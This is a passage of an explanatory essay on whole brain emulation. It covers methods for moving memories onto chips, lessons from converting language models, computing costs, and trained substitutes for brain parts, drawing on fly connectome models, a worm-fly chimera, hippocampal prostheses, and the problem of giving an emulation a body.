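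### Copying, calculating or imitating

A team has three main ways to get a person's memories onto a chip:

| Method | What the team needs | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every neuron and synapse | A good model of each type of neuron, and a great many chips | Anything the models leave out |
| Convert by a known formula | An account of what each circuit computes | Anything the new format can't represent |
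| Distil from recorded behaviour or brain activity | Extensive recordings made while the person was alive | Anything that never affected the recordings |

The formula suits Byrnes's preferred route. For example, if researchers knew how a group of synapses stores the 20-second delay between a tone and the arrival of food, they could read out that delay and write it into the chip's own timing system without having to reproduce the synapses.

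A formula may not exist even when engineers know everything about both formats. *Q-First* (2026) describes a small change to a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each layer of the model multiplies its input x by a table of learned numbers, W. The researchers made it use an earlier value, h, instead. Since x = h + M(h), where M is a complicated function, the original calculation was

Wx = Wh + W·M(h).

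The new version has only h and can only multiply it by a table. No table gives the right answer every time, because M(h) isn't proportional to h. Retraining removed most of the error. In a related design, taking the value from seven half-layers back instead of one made the remaining error about 4.5 times as large.

The result was also hard to judge. After retraining, the converted model scored better than the original because it had been trained on new texts. The researchers had to train the original on the same texts to measure how much performance was lost in the conversion. An emulation team couldn't make this comparison for a person who died before the scan. If the emulation seemed different after a month, nobody could check how the person would have changed in that month.

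Distillation trains one network to imitate another system's outputs instead of copying that system's inner parts. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes using it to avoid most of the neuroscience. The commenter had belonged to a workshop group called "Lo-Fi Uploading", which thought building a brain from its molecular details would be far too complex and expensive. The group wanted to aim directly for a system that behaves like the brain.

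Its plan starts with mice. Researchers would cover a real mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors, including some on the animals, and build a detailed simulation of it called the "mouse matrix". They would then train an artificial network to control a simulated mouse until it behaved like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's parameters from a scan of the mouse's brain. Finally, the researchers would combine the two so they could use whatever mixture of scans and recordings they had.

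The argument for the plan is that a system's inputs and outputs indirectly contain information about its internal structure. The commenter claims only that a network trained on enough of them should recover some of that structure. Two people with different memories can behave identically the whole time they are filmed, and training on their behaviour alone would then produce the same emulation for both. The scan might distinguish them, but only if the second network had already learned how differences in tissue relate to differences in memory. To learn this for people, it would presumably need scans and long recordings from many human brains.

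*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) shows that a system can retain much that its outputs don't reveal. In one experiment, researchers used standard methods to make a language model stop showing its knowledge of Korean. A little further training quickly brought the Korean back, which suggests that much of it was still in the parameters. The researchers then trained a fresh network to imitate the altered model. The new network behaved the same way but relearned Korean much more slowly, which was a success for researchers trying to remove the knowledge. A person who spoke Korean as a child and hasn't used it since would lose it in the same way if a team distilled them from recordings of their adult life.

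Recordings of brain activity contain far more information than recordings of behaviour, but circuits as different as those Prinz and colleagues studied can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers have to stimulate particular neurons to tell such circuits apart. They also cite an estimate that, even for the worm's 302 neurons, an accurate model trained purely on data would need almost ten times as many recordings as currently exist.

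*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* proposes a compromise between distillation and copying. Researchers would train a model of each brain region on whatever data they had, and train all the models together to match whole-brain measurements, such as electrical signals from the scalp. A realistic simulation of a region could replace the trained model whenever one became available. The combined model would first learn from many people, then adapt to one individual using scans of only the regions where that person differs most from others.

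This would make scanning cheaper if people are as alike as Gwern suggests, with only a few megabytes of personal history separating one person from another. That is millions of times less than the lowest estimate of what a brain's synapses can hold, although much of what they hold must be knowledge that most people share. But the unscanned regions would contain a plausible guess based on other people. Someone who asked the emulation about a private memory stored there might get an invented answer, as with the language model trained on a diary.

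### Evidence from converted language models

AI engineers now regularly convert trained networks into formats that take less computing power to run. A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a record of all the text so far and searches it using attention. The record grows with the text, so long documents take a lot of computing power to process. Linear attention replaces the record with a summary of fixed size. There are far more possible texts than possible summaries, so some texts must share the same summary, and some details are lost.

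Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, converted different numbers of layers from ordinary attention in two models with three billion parameters. On short tests of common sense, a converted model did almost as well as the original if it kept ordinary attention in one layer. On RULER, a test of finding details in long texts, every layer mattered. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.87 before conversion and 0.54 when it kept ordinary attention in a quarter of its layers. A model with seven billion parameters fell only from 0.94 to 0.86.

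The score also depended on how Li and colleagues chose which layers to leave unchanged. In one model with a quarter of its layers unchanged, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.75. Their best method restored one layer at a time and measured how much closer the model came to the original. A team with a preserved brain couldn't do this, because it would have no working original to compare with.

More training might not recover what a format can't easily represent. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers handle stored knowledge and very short passages well, but a model needs attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) back. Linear layers learn this kind of recall so much more slowly than attention does that they probably wouldn't catch up even with far longer training.

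The best conversions are nevertheless impressive. In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues replaced every attention block in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each new block combined a fixed-size memory with ordinary attention to the first four tokens and the most recent 512. They first trained the new blocks to reproduce the old blocks' output on 655 million tokens, then trained the whole network on billions more.

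They measured success by the smallest shortfall they had to allow for the converted model to count as matching the original on at least half of the tests. That shortfall was zero for one model and between 0.01 and 0.05 for three others. The biggest remaining gaps were in finding details in long texts and in some scientific reasoning.

Matching the original model on half of the tests may be enough for a cheaper chatbot, but it is a low standard for copying a person. Some of the converted models also did better than the originals, and an AI judge preferred their answers. That is an improvement in a chatbot, but an emulation that argues better than the person did is a less accurate copy. The training also favored performance over accurate copying. Hauzenberger and colleagues gave 90 percent of the weight to predicting text well and only 10 percent to matching the original model, because training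 purely to match it gave worse results. A person has no equivalent of predicting text well, so an emulation team would have to rely on matching.

Conversion may be especially likely to damage what a model learned last. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that it may weaken the effects of the final stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and describes this as a common problem with such methods. But *Stuck on "A"* (2026) reports that a model's persona can survive conversion with almost no extra effort. A converted model with 0.6 billion parameters in that study did badly on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers rearranged the answers, they found a pattern of mistakes that forgetting alone couldn't explain. The model had lost the link between what it knew and the letters that label the answers. If an emulation couldn't recall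 its wedding, the memory might likewise be present but inaccessible, and the team might be able to repair the link.

These engineers have several advantages that an emulation team would lack. They know every parameter and equation of the original, and can run it on as much text as they like. Most of the network keeps its original format, which must help preserve its knowledge. The parameters also stay fixed while the model is in use, so the engineers have no equivalent of the hidden level c to overlook. These advantages suggest that converting a brain would be harder. But the engineers choose small formats to save money, and an emulation team with a large budget could choose a larger one.

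### The price of avoiding conversion

The safest choice is to copy every neuron and synapse and accept that the result will run inefficiently. The memo estimates the computing power this would take for 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, based on a model of intermediate detail from Zanichelli and colleagues. In the model, each neuron has five connected compartments, each synapse can become briefly stronger or weaker, and the program updates everything 10,000 times a second. A synapse takes about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 a second, and a neuron takes about 3.45 million a second. The total is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98 percent of them for synapses.

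An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second at standard precision, so this would require about 209,000 chips even if they never had to wait for data. This estimate also assumes the model is detailed enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much of the biology an emulation has to include.

Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so at least 99.9 percent of the updates occur when no new spike has reached the synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. In this model, a synapse's variables decay exponentially between spikes, so the program can calculate their new values in one step with a formula much like the one for w(t). The conversion is exact, apart from rounding. Each spike takes about 100 operations, so a synapse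 that receives one spike a second needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

The total falls by much less, about 44-fold, because the program still has to update the neurons themselves at every step. Allowing for the difficulty of sending spikes between chips, the memo estimates a 10- to 50-fold reduction. Zanichelli and colleagues add that event-driven methods help less in dense, highly active networks.

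Memory then becomes the main limit. The memo allows 32 bytes per synapse, half of them for information needed for long-term changes. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses would need 5.4 petabytes, almost exactly the amount of fast memory in El Capitan, which became the top-ranked supercomputer for speed in 2024. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the synapses would fill 68,000 of them.

The memo's own estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, which is possible only with compression. The upper figure comes from storing most of the numbers at half precision, which reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes. Keeping the information about long-term changes at full precision would raise the total to about 4.5 petabytes and require 56,000 chips. The lower figure depends on deleting many of the weakest synapses, because 10,000 chips hold only 0.8 petabytes. That is less than 5 bytes per synapse,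 and recording which neuron a synapse connects to takes 4 of them. The memo suggests that a program might remove 50 to 90 percent of synapses, but notes that nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation.

This brings back the problem that copying was supposed to avoid. A synapse that is weak today may be growing toward a high stable level, and deleting it would lose whatever it was about to store. Buying more memory would be safer. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a newer chip, the Blackwell Ultra, which has 288 gigabytes of memory. About 19,000 of these chips could hold every synapse without compression.

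At $2 an hour per chip, 68,000 H100s would cost $136,000 an hour, or about $1.2 billion a year if run continuously. That is expensive for one emulation, but less than the microscopes for the scan would cost. By the memo's figures, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 is equivalent to 40 million H100s, enough to run nearly 600 uncompressed emulations if the chips did nothing else. A well-funded team could therefore run its first emulation without converting the memories to a more efficient format.

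A system of 20,000 chips could not make the emulation think very fast. Each chip would handle 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to calculate a single step, which covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves 9 for exchanging spikes. At ten times human speed they have only 10 microseconds, less than the calculation alone takes. Existing simulations are much slower. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, and each second of brain activity took about two minutes to simulate.

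Copying also works only if the team can model every type of neuron well enough, which Hanson expects to be possible. If a team turned to understanding circuits because its neuron models kept failing, it could not use those models to avoid converting the memories. Byrnes's first reason would still fully apply to that team, and money for chips would not help much.

If copying worked, a later conversion would be much easier. Researchers could run the emulation as often as they liked, record everything, and compare a cheaper version with it from the same starting point. The memo includes a guess that researchers could distil the next few seconds of a person's responses at a reasonable cost, but it expresses much less confidence about how memories and beliefs develop over years. To collect data on one year of that development, researchers would have to let the emulation live through the year,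 which takes 73 days at five times human speed. Researchers would also have to decide whether it is acceptable to put an emulated person through years of experience just to produce training data.

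## Replacing brain parts that are not understood

Any method of moving a person onto chips will leave gaps where the team can neither model the cells nor work out what they do. These gaps are Byrnes's second reason for delay in his 2023 essay *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. AGI developers can fill a gap with anything that lets the whole system work, because the rest of the system will learn to use it. But an emulation team needs a part that does what this person's part did, because the rest of the brain spent decades learning alongside the original.

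Suppose a group of cells signals hunger with a number between 0 and 1, and a person's cortex has learned to look for food when the number passes 0.5. An engineer who doesn't understand the cells builds a replacement that rises and falls at the right times but never goes above 0.4. An AGI that has always had this part will learn to look for food at a lower number. But an emulation of the person starts with the 0.5 threshold already learned, so it won't look for food even when the hunger signal is at its highest.

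A small experiment on the fly visual network built by Lappalainen and colleagues shows the same effect. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) took existing settings trained on the real wiring and put them into a network with random wiring. After five steps of further training on a motion task, the error was 0.698, compared with 0.514 in the real wiring. When both networks started from scratch, the random one did just as well. Dhiman was warning other researchers that the first comparison is unfair, but that comparison is the relevant one for an emulation team, which can't start from scratch.

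The gap shrank quickly with training. After ten steps the errors were 0.557 and 0.499, so a trained system can adapt to a foreign part. Ten steps is very little training, though, and Dhiman's networks had no memories to lose. Few people would mind if an emulated person had to relearn how to use an artificial ear, but if the new part affected everything the person wanted, relearning would change what the team was trying to preserve.

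### The hypothalamus and brainstem

Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply hunger, social instincts and other innate drives, are harder to understand than the cortex. The cortex is fairly uniform, so an explanation of one patch should explain much of the rest. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, each of which works in its own way. Researchers have studied a few of them closely, such as the hunger circuits because of their relevance to obesity, but have mostly neglected the others.

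According to Byrnes, almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They study how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, but few ask how the brain calculates the reward. If this continues, science will understand the learning parts of the brain first, which may be all an AGI developer needs, because the developer can write a reward signal for whatever job the AGI is meant to do. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes worries that somebody might replace an emulation's normal drives with a single drive to maximise share price. That would be a dangerous experiment, and although it might produce a capable machine, the machine wouldn't be an emulation of anyone.

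A faulty reward signal is worse than a faulty hunger signal because the brain learns from it. Take a made-up brain that keeps an estimate v of how rewarding an activity is. After each session, it moves v one percent of the way towards the reward r that it has just received:

v ← v + 0.01(r − v)

Suppose a woman's brain gives her a reward of 1.0 for playing the piano and 0.9 for watching television, and after many years her estimates of these rewards are accurate. Her emulation has a substitute part that gives the correct reward for television but only 0.8 for the piano. The emulation starts with her estimates, so at first it chooses the piano, as she would have. After n sessions, its estimate for the piano is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ. The estimate is still 0.998 after one session, but it drops below 0.9 after 69, and from then on the emulation prefers television. Its memories are intact and its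 learning rule is correct, but the rule adjusts its estimate to match the wrong reward, so a small error in one part changes the emulation's character.

These parts also affect the rest of the brain in unexplained ways. For example, Byrnes asks why certain neurons in the mouse auditory cortex have oxytocin receptors, and he has hundreds or thousands more questions like this. A substitute hypothalamus would have to supply those neurons with oxytocin at the right times, whatever it does there.

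If the circuits are innate, they should be broadly similar in everyone, so researchers could work them out from other people's tissue and reuse the results. Byrnes expects connectomes to help far more with these circuits than with the cortex's learning algorithm, although researchers would still have to interpret them and do follow-up experiments. A standard human hypothalamus would probably be a much better substitute than anything an engineer invented. However, it would give a timid person and a bold one the same drives, which would fit one person's memories better than the other's.

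Animal experiments can supply only some of the answers. Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Researchers took about three decades to explain the oxytocin cells in rats, which they can operate on. AGI could study hundreds of circuits at once, but it couldn't do the same experiments on living people, so the social circuits may be among the last to be understood.

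### A fly brain with a ready-made body

Fly researchers already have to fill gaps of this kind. The connectome that Shiu and colleagues modelled covers the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated leg movements. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, filled this gap with software and released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards some banana, stops to clean itself and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the virtual fly "a real uploaded animal".

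Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. The company had joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust collecting on the antennae, activate the matching sensory neurons.
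2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads through its roughly 140,000 neurons.
3. Software reads a few neurons that Eon chose because of what earlier research had linked them to. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed and MN9 controls feeding. Another group controls grooming.
4. Controllers in the body turn these signals into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

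The walking controllers were trained beforehand to imitate real flies. Eon compares its chosen neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, from which you can learn a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. A living fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and they work in groups.

The brain model therefore selects the fly's behavior, but separate controllers move its legs. According to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. A simulated fly in NeuroMechFly had already behaved very similarly without a connectome. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that such a body can hide the brain model's mistakes, because the controllers turn even a badly timed signal into a well-coordinated step.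 The virtual world may also have been so simple that only one behavior made sense at each moment.

Eon acknowledges in its technical post that the activity in the visual system is "somewhat 'decorative'", because it has little influence on what the fly does. The brain model has no learning or hormones, and Eon set the link between neural activity and movement by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. The company doesn't regard the fly as proof that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

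Eon was less careful in its publicity. Alex Wissner-Gross, one of the founders, wrote that the fly was "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?*. That is hard to reconcile with walking controllers trained by imitation. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy", which is also the share of predictions that Shiu and colleagues' brain model got right in their own tests. If the number comes from those tests, it doesn't measure how the virtual fly walks. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is "not a full blown copy". He prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

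### A worm brain that walks like a fly

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group released a deliberately absurd counterpart. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) put the brain of the worm *C. elegans* into the virtual body of a fly. The fly's 148 sensors measure the angles of its legs and body and how those angles are changing. The team fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in a random mixture, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or smell. The worm's 302 neurons then passed the activity along the worm's real wiring.

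At the other end, an artificial network took signals from the worm's motor neurons and sent commands to 42 motors in the fly's six legs. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, giving it a high score when the legs moved like those of real flies. They never adjusted the worm's connections.

The chimera walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. A worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its whole body. Brunton and colleagues conclude that nothing can be learned about either animal from the model. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and they think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's neural network.

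Brunton and colleagues didn't test that last claim. One of the three reviewers for the journal eLife objected, and wanted them to shuffle the worm's connections, or replace the worm with a random network or some other simple system, and see whether the fly still walked. Another reviewer pointed out that worms move by rhythmic bending, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. Brunton and colleagues attribute the regular cycles in the worm's neurons to signals coming back from the stepping legs, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Walking may also be unusually easy to fake. The third reviewer suspected that making a worm's brain steer a fly by sight would be harder.

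The same reviewer asked how anyone would have recognised a bad model if the team had used a fly's brain and connected its senses properly. In this case, everyone knew from the start that the brain was wrong. An emulation team would have a brain that looked right and a person who seemed to behave normally, even though a trained part might be producing most of that behaviour.

Eon's controllers could also already walk before a brain was attached, whereas the network in the chimera was trained to get results from this particular worm. Either approach could cause problems in an emulation. A ready-made part might respond to little of what the brain sends it, and a part trained in place might learn to compensate for errors in the emulated brain.

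### Whether the wiring did any work

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison the reviewer wanted, using the fly's own connectome. The researchers placed the connectome between a trained network that took in sensory information and another that produced movements, and gave each neuron trainable settings for properties that a connectome doesn't record. The system first learned to imitate an existing controller and then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three alternatives the same way and measured how many degrees each virtual fly's orientation was off target.

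| Network in the middle | Error when walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error in the sharpest turns at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Real fly wiring | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Rewired, with the same number of inputs and outputs for each neuron | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random wiring | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

The network with the fly's real wiring did best, and the random network did badly in sharp turns. This counts against the idea that any network of neurons will work if there is a flexible network on either side of it. But an ordinary artificial network was less than two degrees worse than the real wiring at walking straight, and anyone watching a video of the two would have trouble telling which was which.

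The real wiring also outperformed the alternatives when some of the biology was wrong or missing. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, although it is mostly inhibitory in the fly brain. When they left out the connection strengths altogether, the real wiring still beat every alternative. Training evidently compensated for these faults. That is useful for robotics, but it means that an emulation's good performance can't show whether its connections have the correct signs and strengths.

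Dhiman's results are less favourable to the real wiring, which lost its advantage on the motion task when both networks started from scratch. Five or ten training steps may be too few for an advantage to appear. One of Dhiman's rewired control networks also kept at least two-thirds of the real wiring, because it was made with 250,000 swaps that each changed two of about 1.5 million connections.

In September 2026 the question reached a much larger audience. Within days, programmers had connected the new, freely available connectome of a male fruit fly to video games. Alex Wormuth had it play Doom, a shooting game. According to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, each frame of the game stimulated the fly's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity worked the controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine cells as a learning signal. Jessica Paquette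 used the same connectome to play Super Mario 64. According to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), her video shows Mario repeatedly bumping into walls. Other people built versions for Minecraft and for Beat Saber, a rhythm game.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most lacked a working loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that the fly had been trained too heavily on one piece of music and could not play others, so it was making little use of what it saw. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which trained a very flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome until the fly played well.

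Mineault is more hopeful about the map itself, which, unlike the one Eon used, includes the ventral nerve cord. Researchers could in principle replace the ready-made walking controllers with the fly's own circuits, but they would still have to estimate everything that a wiring diagram leaves out. Mineault also notes that fly brains are very alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does comes from learning. A trained substitute could therefore get more wrong in a human brain than in a fly's.

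This does not discredit the fly brain models. Shiu and colleagues tested theirs against living flies, neuron by neuron, without a trained body that could hide its errors. A simulated fly that walks is weak evidence that its brain model is accurate, because many different systems can make a fly walk.

### Human for half a minute

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers what would happen if a team used machine learning to fill the gaps in a human emulation. The emulation might be just like a human for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge. Its trained parts would learn as well as human neurons do, but by different methods, so the mind they built would become more and more alien.

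One argument is that many designs could do a useful job in a given gap, but few of them work the way the human part does. Training picks whichever design scores well, and usefulness is much easier to score than humanness. Training a part to imitate people doesn't solve this. Language models show that fairly accurate imitation is easy to get, but that it is much harder to get something that responds to new situations as a human would, for human reasons.

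The 30 seconds is only an illustration, and the author admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience. The fly experiments support only the first half of the argument, by showing that training can produce the right behaviour from the wrong mechanisms. They don't test the second half, because the chimera's worm neurons had fixed connections and Eon's fly can't learn, so neither could drift in the way the author describes. Nobody has yet built a brain model that can both learn and run long enough to test it.

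Some faults would probably show much sooner than others. If a substitute disturbs fast signalling, errors could build up within seconds, and the team would notice at once. If it distorts what the brain learns, as with the woman who gives up the piano, the emulation could pass for the original for weeks. The slower fault is more dangerous because people may rely on the emulation before anyone notices the problem.

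A trained part can also stray further from biology when training has more freedom. Lappalainen and colleagues kept the fly's wiring fixed, which left training little room to go wrong, and one recording could expose the versions that did. The only thing keeping the network that drove the worm-brained fly close to biology was a set of leg movements to copy. A team that has to train a substitute would therefore do well to give it the scanned wiring and any available recordings, and to train only what these don't determine.

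The substitutes matter most to people who want emulation for safety. According to the author, every gap a team fills by training weakens their reason for trusting a copy of a decent person, and tends to add ability without much humanity. If the gaps are in the circuits for social instincts, the team could end up with a very capable mind that lacks the qualities it chose the person for.

### Where substitutes have worked

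The best evidence in favour of substitutes comes from the hippocampus. Signals involved in forming memories pass from one of its areas, CA3, to another, CA1. Dong Song, Theodore Berger and colleagues developed a model that uses the spikes in CA3 to predict which CA1 neurons will fire. Researchers fit the model to recordings instead of reproducing the tissue between the two areas. It calculates how incoming spikes add up, how a neuron's own last spike affects it, how much random noise there is and when the total is high enough to trigger a new spike.

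This was enough to replace the connection between CA3 and CA1 in rats. Researchers chemically disabled the connection, then bridged it with a chip that recorded on one side and stimulated on the other. The rats had to remember one option during a delay and then choose the other. *Memory Prosthesis* reports that they succeeded over 90 percent of the time with the chip and under 50 percent without it, which is no better than guessing.

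Researchers have also tried the model in eight people with epilepsy, and it accurately predicted CA1 spikes from CA3 activity, according to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review. The researchers took the stimulation patterns from each patient's own successful attempts to remember something. These patterns worked significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency, a control that the chimera lacked, so the model had captured something specific to that person's brain.

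An emulation team couldn't easily copy the method, because the model learned from the connection it was going to replace while that connection still worked. A sliced brain has no activity to record. The patients also kept their hippocampi, which the device only assisted. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (2022) notes that a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus, and that methods which depend on the surrounding network may stop working as damage spreads. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, focused on specific features and categories of what a patient has to remember. Another review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, still describes the field as largely exploratory, because nobody fully understands how human memory works.

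Many people who have lost brain tissue are still recognisably themselves, so the rest of a person's trained model can evidently survive the loss of some parts. A bad substitute may do more harm than a missing part, because it would keep sending misleading signals. For some gaps, the safest choice might be to leave them empty. That wouldn't work for the brainstem, where even a small injury can cause coma or death.

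Substitutes therefore look most promising for parts with a narrow job and well-understood inputs and outputs. Although the Carboncopies Foundation criticizes Eon's fly, it thinks there is probably room for some replacements of this kind, and that steering a body this way may be fine. It is much more concerned about using them for thoughts, memories and emotions.

A volunteer willing to have electrodes implanted before death could provide the recordings for a few such parts, as the epilepsy patients did. No one could do this for hundreds of small circuits deep in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The team would have to understand those circuits or use standard versions built from other people's brains, and any differences from the volunteer's own circuits would remain in the emulation.

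## Giving the emulated brain a body

Byrnes's fourth reason for delay is that an emulated brain may cope badly with new senses, limbs and surroundings, even if every part of it works. The person's trained model has spent decades running a body that is now gone. It has learned how strong the arms are, how long a signal takes to come back from the feet and which aches to ignore. The person's moods also depended partly on hormones from glands outside the brain.

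Zanichelli and colleagues set out two opposing views of how closely the emulation's body must match the original. On one view, a faithful emulation may need a close copy. Motor skills fit the length and weight of particular limbs, the spinal cord stores some of the adjustments, and hormones shape a person's temperament. On the other view, the brain holds the memories and personality. People keep both after losing limbs, organs, retinas or cochleas, so a body only has to let the emulation act and sense the results. The second view assumes that the emulation can adapt, which a frozen emulation could not do.

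Sandberg and Bostrom lean towards the second view in the roadmap they wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They distinguish an "adequate" body, which gives the emulation enough information to function and act, from a "convincing" one, which feels like the original. Early emulations need only an adequate body, so Sandberg and Bostrom don't expect the body to be a major bottleneck.

### Three links to rebuild

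The most obvious link is the loop between the senses and movement. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) describes it as many nested loops. Commands from the brain reach the muscles through motor neurons in the spinal cord. Sensors in the muscles and tendons signal stretch and force, and the nervous system can adjust the stretch sensors' sensitivity. Muscles respond slowly and nerves are long, so feedback arrives late, and the brain compensates by predicting where the body will be.

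Suppose a hand is moving at one metre per second and its feedback arrives 100 milliseconds late. The brain has learned to assume that the hand is 10 centimetres further along than it feels. If a simulated body sends the same feedback after only 20 milliseconds, the hand is just 2 centimetres further along, so the brain's estimate is wrong by 8 centimetres and its reaching gets worse. The simplest repair is to slow down the simulated nerves, which requires knowing the original delays.

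The spinal cord is a bigger worry because it also learns, and a scan of the brain alone would miss what the cord has learned. Sandberg and Bostrom put the cord at 13.5 million neurons and 2.5 percent of the brain's weight, so imaging it would add roughly 400 microscope-years to the 16,000 needed for one pass over the brain with fast expansion microscopy. If nobody preserves the cord when the person dies, the team would have to attach a generic one and let the brain adapt to it, which Sandberg and Bostrom think could take subjective months, as rehabilitation does after an injury. The simulated body would be more or less paralysed in the meantime. Three subjective months would take 18 days at five times human speed, but 30 years at the speed of the 2024 simulation that needed two minutes for each second of brain activity.

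A second link connects the brain to the inner organs. Nerves from the heart, lungs, gut and bladder signal pressure, stretch and damage, and the brain adjusts the organs in response. Switching these signals off would not necessarily make the organs feel normal, because the brain expects a certain level of activity from a healthy organ. If the bladder's stretch signal were stuck at a high value, the emulated person might feel an urgent need to urinate that nothing could relieve.

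The third link is the blood, which brings the brain hormones, nutrients, salts and dissolved gases. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the human body contains 2,000 to 2,500 kinds of these small molecules. Only some of them enter the brain, and their levels mostly change over seconds or longer, so a computer could easily track them. Knowing what each one does to each type of neuron is much harder, and depends on molecular data that a connectome leaves out. A wrong value could also be very unpleasant for the emulation. For example, raised carbon dioxide makes people feel that they are suffocating, and an emulation without simulated lungs could not lower the level by breathing.

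### A map that joins the brain to the nerve cord

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in June 2026) shows how closely some of these links are connected in a fly. It maps the brain and ventral nerve cord of one adult female. Earlier teams had mapped the two parts in different flies, which cut the neurons running between them. The new map has about 160,000 neurons, and 155 proofreaders spent a total of about 30 work-years correcting it. It stops at the edge of the central nervous system, so the researchers used earlier work to identify which neurons lead to which muscles, glands and sense organs.

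They then estimated how strongly every neuron influences every other. In their calculation, a steady input activates one neuron, and each neuron downstream adds up the signals it receives until the activity settles. A connection counts for more if it supplies a larger share of the receiving cell's synapses. They repeated the calculation to score 24 billion pairs of neurons.

In the fly, the cells that drive muscles, glands and inner organs are influenced mainly by sensory cells in the same part of the body. For example, sensors in the throat have the strongest influence on the throat's motor neurons. Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, have a weaker influence, which might stop the fly from eating when the crop fills too fast. Another circuit seems to control landing. One neuron from the brain makes the legs extend as the fly approaches a surface, and touch and position sensors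 in the legs can shut that neuron down through another cell, probably once the feet make contact.

A fly's brain cut off from its body would therefore lose the circuits that handle most of the details of movement. The brain regions for navigation and smell have relatively little direct influence on muscles or glands, and Bates and colleagues think these regions supervise the local loops. That is fairly encouraging for emulation, because a team might preserve the supervising regions and use ready-made controllers for walking, as Eon did with its virtual fly. But the brain would also lose a lot of input. About 2,400 neurons carry signals up from the nerve cord, compared with about 1,300 that carry signals down.

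Some neurons also take part in more than one of the three links. A neuron called DNg27 connects both to motor neurons that power the wings and to brain cells that release a hormone for mobilising energy. A virtual fly with good wings but no hormones would reproduce only this neuron's effect on the wings. So it would probably be a mistake to build and test each link separately and assume that they will work together.

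All of this is inferred from wiring, which predicted neural responses poorly in the worm. The scores don't account for whether a connection excites or inhibits, and the map does not yet include neuropeptides. Bates and colleagues present the scores as predictions for experiments to test, and did not cut any connections to observe the effect on the brain.

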